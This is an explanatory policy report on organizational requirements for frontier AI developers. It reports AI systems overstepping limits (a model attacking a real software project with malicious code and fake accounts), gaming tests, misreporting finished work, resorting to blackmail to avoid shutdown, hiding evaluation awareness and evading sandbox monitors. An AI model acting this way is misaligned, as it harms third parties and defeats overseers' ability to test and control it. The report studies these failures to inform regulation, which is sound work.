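# Organizational requirements for AI developers where technical alignment safeguards are lacking

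## Misalignment and the state of technical safeguards against it

Organizational requirements for AI developers are legal duties about a company's people, powers, procedures or records. They differ from rules about the product, such as a minimum test score for a model. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because no known technical method reliably makes such a model pursue only what its developers intend.

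The duties fall into four kinds. Rules on safety teams determine who in the company works on the risk and what staff, computing power and authority they have. Board oversight duties make directors responsible for knowing about the risk and supervising how managers handle it. Record-keeping duties require the company to document its safety plans, its research and its own estimate of how dangerous its models are. Escalation duties give an engineer who sees something alarming a way to reach someone with the knowledge and power to act on it. It is unclear whether these four kinds of duties change what companies do, and so lower the risk, or mainly produce paperwork.

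These duties matter more when technical safeguards are weaker. As of late 2026, the safeguards help, but nobody can yet show that they are sufficient.

### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend and would not approve. In a case from July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model targeted a real software project outside the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment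 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations.

Nobody had asked the model to target the maintainer, so this counts as misalignment rather than misuse. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write phishing emails. Developers can counter misuse by screening users and refusing harmful requests, but these defences do little against misalignment because there may be no harmful request to refuse.

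Milder cases are common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each. All five took shortcuts that were against the rules or outside the task, such as searching the web for answers or getting around the limits of the test environment. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

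Specialists read this kind of evidence differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about later ones. The essay predates the incidents of 2026. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic because of everyday failures. Models sometimes produce write-ups that convince a reviewer that work was done when it was not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that specific trick.

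### Alignment training

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, and its developer then trains it further to behave as intended. The standard approach, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe it, starts from a written statement of intended behaviour, often called a model spec or constitution. The developer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on examples of conduct that fits the statement. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces responses and training strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well. This training does not guarantee the intended behaviour, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that the model's behaviour might not always reflect the document.

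*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what works. It used fictional dilemmas to test whether models would misbehave when doing so served their goals. In one, a model reading office emails learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

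Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such cases, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

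Other training did carry over. The team built a small set of conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on these conversations matched the best result on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution mixed with stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

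It is uncertain how far these successes extend. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related experiment in which a model trained on documents portraying aligned AIs scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents portraying misaligned AIs. The methods were not identical, so the result does not refute Anthropic's, but it does show that the general approach is not guaranteed to work. Seven months after the Kutasov paper, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

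A lawmaker who still wanted to require a specific method would most likely choose training on examples of good conduct in the situations that cause concern, which lowered the rate from 22% to 15%. The more effective method is fragile. When Kutasov and colleagues left out one step, in which a model rewrites the sample answers to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. They also caution that other companies' models may respond differently. A statute requiring "alignment training" would have no effect on frontier developers, since they all do some already, and a statute requiring a particular method might mandate a technique that fails on other developers' models.

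The case for a technical mandate is stronger where the failure is already well understood. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training fixes for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. A regulator could reasonably ask for progress on problems like these. But all ten problems already had a public measure, and no one had a measure for the failure involving fake accounts and a harried software maintainer before it happened.

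### Alignment testing

Testing is meant to show whether the training worked. Evaluators stage situations in which a model could gain something by misbehaving, run them many times and count how often it does. In automated audits, another AI system holds long conversations with the model, and a judge model grades the transcripts. Because the results are percentages, a legal pass mark seems feasible, such as a ban on releasing any model that misbehaves in more than 1% of runs.

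Models increasingly recognize tests. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A high rate of suspicion does not prove that a model behaves better because of it, but the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case where suspicion seems to have mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, and this turned out to be because it had become much better at recognizing them.

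Evaluators cannot simply discard the runs in which a model voices suspicion, because a model may not say that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated a model's internal states into readable text and found cases where Claude believed it was in a test but did not say so. Anthropic now routinely looks for signs of such beliefs. It found them tied to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published almost nothing on how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's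 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

A model can also use the suspicion that it is being tested as an excuse to misbehave. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July exercise as a simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning treats the scenario as unreal.

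A failed test is better evidence than a passed one. A law could sensibly make a bad result trigger an investigation, but treating a good result as clearance is much harder to defend, partly because models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on the test can improve its score while leaving most of the problem in place, which gives a company under pressure to reach a pass mark an easy way to do so. They acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out scenarios in which a model would choose catastrophic action.

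### Monitoring

Monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour as it happens, in case training and testing missed something. Typically, one AI model reviews the commands another runs and the reasoning text, or chain of thought, it writes while planning. The monitor can block an action or call a person. Reasoning text is especially useful because it may reveal a plan before the model carries it out. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it when it does something undesirable. They report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

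One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, according to 凤凰网, the limit was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has nothing to check when the model works without writing. OpenAI has also found that its agents write much less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored.

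AISI ran a second experiment on monitors with access only to a model's actions. Researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in roughly one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Lindsey cites the same concern as a reason to build monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

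### What a law can already specify

Some technical measures are concrete enough to put in a rule today. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could restart most of its work. The first two could readily become legal duties. An inspector can check whether a test environment can reach the internet, or what share of a company's AI agents run under a monitor, without knowing the models' goals. A well-isolated sandbox should contain a model even if it misbehaves.

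UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out practices that the institute wants to develop with industry and that could later inform formal standards, though the institute says it does not want to mandate them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The wording of a rule therefore matters, because coverage measures only how much a monitor examines. A company could report 100% coverage with a monitor that missed 45% of the break-outs in AISI's experiment. Someone has to notice when the catch rate is falling and have the authority to act.

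AISI's incident was one of several in the sector, including a break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It began with the institute's decision to switch on internet access, to give the model the tools a real attacker would have. This was its normal practice at the time. The institute therefore changed how its staff make decisions about risk during tests, as well as repairing the sandbox.

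## The argument for regulating how a company is run

A regulator can intervene when a company plans its work, when it carries the work out, or when the work affects other people. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by which of these stages they target. Technology-based rules prescribe the means, such as a particular filter for a factory chimney. Performance-based rules prescribe the result, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the company choose how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires companies to analyse their own hazards and plan their own measures, and usually also to follow the plan, without prescribing specific means or results.

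American meat plants have worked under a management rule since the late 1990s. Each plant lists what could contaminate its food at every stage of processing and identifies the steps where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets its own limit for each of those steps and records whether it stayed within that limit. Government inspectors review the plan and the records, and they can take their own samples.

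### One duty, written three ways

A legislature could write a duty about misalignment in any of these forms. The clauses below are invented, and real ones would be longer.

- Prescribing the means: "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall train it on at least 10,000 examples of an AI system refusing to act against its developer's intentions."
- Prescribing the result: "A developer shall not release a frontier model that takes harmful unauthorized actions in more than 1% of runs of the official test."
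- Prescribing the management: "A developer shall identify the ways in which its models could act against its intentions, adopt and follow a plan to control them, name an officer who decides whether work may continue, and record each decision with its reasons."

The clause on means is the easiest to inspect but the most likely to go out of date. Kutasov and colleagues soon found methods that worked much better than training on such refusals, but the law would still require that training.

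The clause on results comes closest to what the public wants, but its effectiveness depends on the official test, which a model may recognize and a company can train for.

Under the management clause, an inspector can check that the officer exists, the records are complete and the company followed its plan, but it is much harder to check whether the plan was any good. A company could list few hazards, adopt weak measures and appoint an officer who approves everything, and still comply.

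Legislators can also combine forms of regulation. The US Department of Agriculture adds limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its management rule for meat plants. A law on misalignment could similarly add a fixed requirement to isolate test environments from the internet.

### When management rules are the better choice

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends largely on what each kind of rule costs the government to design and enforce. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, it should usually prescribe the result, because companies will then look for the least expensive way to achieve it. If companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, the government can work out a good method once and require it everywhere. The case for management rules is strongest where measurement is difficult and the industry is varied or changing.

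Safety is hard to measure in the food and chemical industries. Meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. Serious chemical accidents are so rare that a plant without one may be well run or merely lucky. Similarly, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that an AI company's models are safe. Unlike a chemical tank, a misaligned model may also behave differently during an inspection.

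It is less clear whether frontier AI counts as a varied industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, and a regulator could get to know ten companies well. But Coglianese and Lazer also require the technology to be stable, and frontier AI clearly is not. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it spends longer on each question, and a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A California bill vetoed that month would have applied to models above a training computation threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly would not have covered the smaller model.

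Requiring the regulator to approve each plan before the company acts on it is a strong form of management rule, and it is more practical because there are few companies. Coglianese and Lazer report that Canada does this for fish processors, while the less well-funded US Food and Drug Administration checks plans afterwards. Approval is useful only if the regulator's staff can judge a plan. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could assess only whether the plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was well designed. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

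### Applying the argument to AI

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to general-purpose models, which they compare to a Swiss army knife. People use the same model for so many purposes that no regulator could list the risks in advance. A test of accuracy might be enough for a model that takes orders at a restaurant. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and the original test would not cover those answers. Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation is arguably the only kind equipped to handle such variety.

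In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum would require a company to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it by attacking it, correct the problems it finds and then repeat the cycle. Outside auditors or the regulator would check the work, because companies might otherwise "go through the motions". Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

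Most of their examples are harms that someone could describe in advance, such as a self-driving car that fails to recognize a pedestrian or hiring software that favours men. They distinguish companies with harmful goals from tools that learned the wrong objective and tools that defy their makers, which they compare to a dog that ignores its handler. Both kinds of tool are misaligned. But their argument rests mainly on the variety of uses, and a model with only one use could be badly misaligned. The case for management rules as a response to misalignment depends more on the difficulty of measurement and the speed of change.

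Ball and Ramakrishnan give reasons more directly related to misalignment. Training builds the dangerous tendencies into a model, and the people who use it can rarely detect or correct them, so a rule about use comes too late. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them. The danger can also spread beyond one model, for example if a company has a misaligned model help build its successors or monitor its security. They therefore suggest that a law should cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year, and address the company's activities as a whole.

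### Why companies need an order

Companies already have some reasons to manage their hazards, so Coglianese and Lazer ask when a legal duty would change what a company does. In their model, a company first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, *C*, and learns *M*, its own profit or loss from carrying out the plan, only after planning. If it expects *M* to exceed *C*, and *M* turns out to be positive, it will plan and act without a law. If planning looks too expensive but *M* would turn out positive, the government need only enforce planning. If *M* is negative, the company will shelve the plan unless the government also enforces carrying it out. Coglianese and Lazer think the government most commonly has to enforce both.

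Everyday misbehaviour by AI models is probably one of the easier problems, because a model that pretends to have finished its work is a bad product and its developer will want to fix it. Developers have less incentive to address rare and severe misalignment. Looking for it takes staff and computing power, the remedy may be a delay that helps competitors, and most of the people protected are not customers.

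Enforcing only the second step can backfire. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the company will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the company to adopt at a cost of $2 million. Planning now loses the company $100,000 on average, so it stops planning. An AI developer that must delay a release whenever it finds signs of misalignment has the same reason not to search hard for them.

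The law therefore has to enforce the search as well as the response. Coglianese and Lazer suggest giving the regulator access to the company's analysis, penalizing false data, protecting whistleblowers and requiring some independent measurement. Coglianese warns in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, that even then such rules can become "rote paperwork exercises" over time. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judge the benefits of such strategies too unreliable to make them the main form of environmental protection.

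### When the company does not know the answer either

The argument depends on the assumption that companies can find solutions more easily than the government can. Coglianese and Lazer state this assumption openly, and it is reasonable for food. A meat processor knows its own equipment and knows that cooking kills bacteria. Once the law requires it to look for a hazard, it can usually control that hazard.

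A frontier developer knows more than the government about its own models because it has the training data, test results and logs. But it has no reliable way to fix misalignment, and requiring it to write a plan will not give it one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized companies' published safety policies for vague plans to reduce risk, but acknowledged that the vagueness might reflect real uncertainty about what works.

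*Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2018) describes a version of management regulation for such cases, based on Norway's offshore oil and gas industry. It assumes that neither the regulator nor the companies know what needs to be done. The regulator should make companies search their operations for hazards and, because every search will miss some, report failures that could be early signs of a catastrophe. Companies trace the causes, warn others in a similar position and change the next generation of equipment. These rules require a company to keep learning, even if it had no solution at the start.

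This approach suits part of the problem. The behaviour behind the July 2026 incident also appeared in other companies' models, so a duty to report such incidents would help every developer look for the same fault. But the approach depends on people seeing and surviving small failures before a large one happens. A misaligned model that hides what it is doing may produce few small failures that people can see, and the first visible failure might be serious.

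A company that cannot fix misalignment can still decide whether to continue, slow down or stop. It can keep a model off the internet, postpone a release or decline to train a more capable successor. The law can determine who makes these decisions, when, and on what evidence.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how this might develop. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As the systems became more dangerous, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run and eventually require companies to get approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If a company could not assure the regulator that the risk was low enough, the run would not go ahead. A run could therefore be stopped because its risks were unknown, whereas a rule that only tells companies to respond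 to warnings would let it proceed.

It is difficult to decide what "low enough" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to tie acceptable risk to actual harms and how to weigh competing aims when uncertainty is high. A management duty can force a named person to make the decision and give reasons, but that person may still decide badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raises a related objection in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which says that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A company could then follow an inadequate plan in full without breaking any rule. Pre-approval would address this only if the regulator were able and willing to refuse.

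### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows where organizational requirements could help and where they could not:

risk = *m* × (1 − *d* × *a* × *s*)

Here *m* is the chance that dangerous misaligned behaviour arises, *d* is the chance that someone notices it in time, *a* is the chance that the warning then leads to a decision to act, and *s* is the chance that the action works. The company averts the harm only if all three steps succeed, so the formula multiplies *d*, *a* and *s*. All the numbers below are invented.

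Let *m* be 0.10 and *s* be 0.9. Suppose reforming the company's procedures raises *a* from 0.3 to 0.9, so managers act on nine out of ten warnings instead of three.

| Chance of noticing in time (*d*) | Risk before the reform | Risk after the reform | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0865 | 0.0595 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.0987 | 0.0960 | under 3% |

The same reform does ten times as much good in absolute terms when people notice half of the dangerous behaviour as when they notice a twentieth of it. Excellent procedures for handling warnings do little for a company that rarely gets one.

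Better detection also reduces risk more when a company has good procedures. Starting from the worse case, with *d* at 0.05 and *a* at 0.3, raising *d* alone to 0.5 cuts the risk by about 12% and raising *a* alone cuts it by under 3%, but raising both cuts it by about 40%, far more than the two separate reductions combined. Technical monitoring research and decision-making rules therefore complement each other, and a government that funds the research has more reason to require the rules.

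The reply about stopping mostly concerns *s*. If a company will only consider retraining, and nobody knows how to retrain the model reliably, *s* might be 0.2. Even with *d* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.9, the risk is 0.091. If the company is also prepared to shut the model down, *s* might return to 0.9 and the risk to 0.0595. Shutting it down would not always work, since the model may already have done the damage.

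Approval before training can instead reduce *m*. If it prevented a third of the dangerous behaviour from arising, the risk would fall by a third whatever the value of *d*, which makes it attractive where detection is poor. However, the regulator would have to identify the dangerous projects in advance or hold back many safe ones too.

The main organizational requirements act on different terms:

| Requirement | Term it can move | How |
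|---|---|---|
| A safety team with staff and computing power | *d* and *s*; over time, *m* | It tests and monitors models, and it develops remedies and better training |
| Board oversight | *a* and *m* | Directors can insist on a costly response, or on a slower pace of development |
| Plans, research records and risk reports | *d* and *a* | They bring scattered evidence together and make a warning harder to ignore |
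| Escalation channels | *a* | They take a warning to someone who can act on it |
| Stop authority, the recognized power to halt a training run, test or release | *a* and *s* | The person who receives the warning can act at once, even without a cure |

The table shows what each requirement could do if the company took it seriously. An underfunded safety team might leave *d* unchanged, and a board that never asks difficult questions will not change *a*.

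### False assurance

A requirement can also make matters worse. A company that has a safety committee, a long risk report and a clean audit may feel entitled to take more chances. It might train the next model sooner or give its agents access to more systems. Officials and customers might also scrutinize it less. In the formula, this raises *m*.

The proportional increase in *m* that would cancel the benefit of the reform is the risk before the reform divided by the risk after it, minus one. With *d* at 0.5, *m* would have to rise by about 45%, from 0.10 to 0.145. That would take a large change in behaviour, so the reform is probably still worth having. With *d* at 0.05, a rise of about 3% would be enough. The company would only have to become slightly bolder, and it would be unlikely to notice the mistake because it sees so little of what its models do wrong.

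Detection may be getting harder. In the UK AI Security Institute's weakest sandbox, the newest model tested evaded the monitor far more often than earlier ones. This result is a reason to be wary of assuming that *d* is high, or of treating a company's compliance as evidence that its models are safe. It does not provide a value for *d*, which would have to cover every kind of dangerous behaviour.

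The incentive not to look causes a similar problem. If managers must act on nearly every warning, *a* rises, but teams that want to avoid delays may test less thoroughly, which lowers *d*. In the example, a fall in *d* from 0.5 to about 0.17 would cancel the benefit of raising *a* from 0.3 to 0.9. A law that requires companies to act on warnings therefore also needs to protect testing, by setting a minimum level or letting outsiders do some of it.

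## What laws and agreements require today

A legislature can set an organizational requirement at four strengths. It can order a company to describe its arrangements, to have certain arrangements, to have adequate ones, or to prove to an outsider that they work. For example, a law could cover the authority to stop dangerous tests. If the company only has to describe its arrangements, it publishes a paragraph on how it decides whether to halt a test. If it must have certain arrangements, it gives a named officer the power to halt tests. If the arrangements must be adequate, the officer also needs enough staff, information and standing to use that power. If the company must prove that they work, an auditor examines past tests and reports whether the officer stopped the ones that should have been stopped.

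American rules are still fairly weak. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's begins in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly audits in 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The European Union's code goes further on how companies organize themselves, but signing it is voluntary. A separate agreement binds only OpenAI, which accepted duties for its board in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

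### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way such an incident could happen, so it covers severe misalignment as well as misuse.

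Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including reviewing risks before a release, using outside assessors, responding to incidents, and "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

The word "approaches" lets each company choose its own arrangements. A developer meets the duty to publish whether it writes that its chief executive decides on every release after hearing from the safety team, or that a safety officer can veto a release. The second developer has taken on more, because the state can penalize a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and overruling the officer would be a violation. A complaint over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex rests on this duty to comply. The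 risk of a penalty gives cautious developers a reason to promise little, although they can change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest penalty for one violation. If following the framework would delay a profitable model by a month, the fine alone is unlikely to make the company comply. Fear of bad publicity or of penalties for several violations might still do so.

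SB 53 is most specific about warnings from staff. A large developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Every month, it must update the person who made the report on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. These steps are mandatory regardless of what the company commits to in its framework.

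The reporting channel is for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may have no right to use it. The statute requires that directors receive the reports but not that they act on them. The $1 million penalty does not apply to the channel, but employees can sue. A company that punishes an employee for a protected report must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

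Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project during the UK exercise probably fits none of them, because it injured nobody and the fake accounts were meant to deceive the project's maintainer, not Anthropic.

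### New York and Illinois

New York's law is close to California's but somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects. "Handles" refers to current practice, while California's word, "approach", could cover little more than intentions. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

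MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version of the act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The act therefore doesn't require New York companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel like California's, although the large developers that California already covers need one anyway.

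Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This power could matter more than the differences in wording, because the office may be able to specify what a detailed description of governance must contain. Hochul has suggested that the state could later require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

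That first full-time hire came only in September, about three months before the law was due to start. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. They will share the office's running costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November.

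Illinois's SB 315 copies much of this and adds an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026, despite what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

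The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

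"Empowerment" is an unusual word in these statutes because it concerns what a safety officer has the power to do. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises companies to expect auditors to check whether the people in charge have the authority and resources for the job. The firm suggests preparing evidence such as board oversight, a chief AI safety officer and written escalation procedures. It also warns that few auditors will qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

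Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended. This is an improvement, but a weak plan can still pass an audit. If a company's framework lets the chief executive approve any release after a ten-minute briefing, and the briefings take place, an auditor would have to find that the company followed its framework. The auditor could criticize the arrangement when assessing internal controls, but the statute does not require the company to fix it.

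### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 has no rules on boards or safety staff. Those appear in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which deals with severe risks, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

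By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Commitment 8 of the chapter deals with organization. Signatories promise "clear responsibilities" at every level of the company, "appropriate resources" for the people who hold them, and "a healthy risk culture". The Code divides responsibility into four roles and presumes that a company has met the first promise if it fills them as follows:

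- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and "must not also be responsible" for research or products.
- A head of internal audit or similar figure, with a supporting team, tells the board whether the system is adequate.

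The separation in the third role is the most demanding part. An executive whose bonus depends on launching a model has a reason to judge it safe, so the Code assigns monitoring to someone without that interest. SB 53 would let the same person do both jobs, as long as the developer's framework described that arrangement.

The resources must include people, money, information and computing power. The Code doesn't set amounts but requires that they suit the risk. It also gives examples of signs a company could use to check its culture, such as whether staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and whether reporting channels are "actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately". A company does not have to meet these examples.

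Signatories also agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but must justify them and add a safety margin. Before putting a model on the market, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it made the decision. The report is more detailed than anything American state officials receive. At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it.

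The AI Office still has to judge whether the resources are "appropriate" and the justification sound, and it could find this as hard as US meat inspectors did. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit technical staff as aggressively as the UK's institute had.

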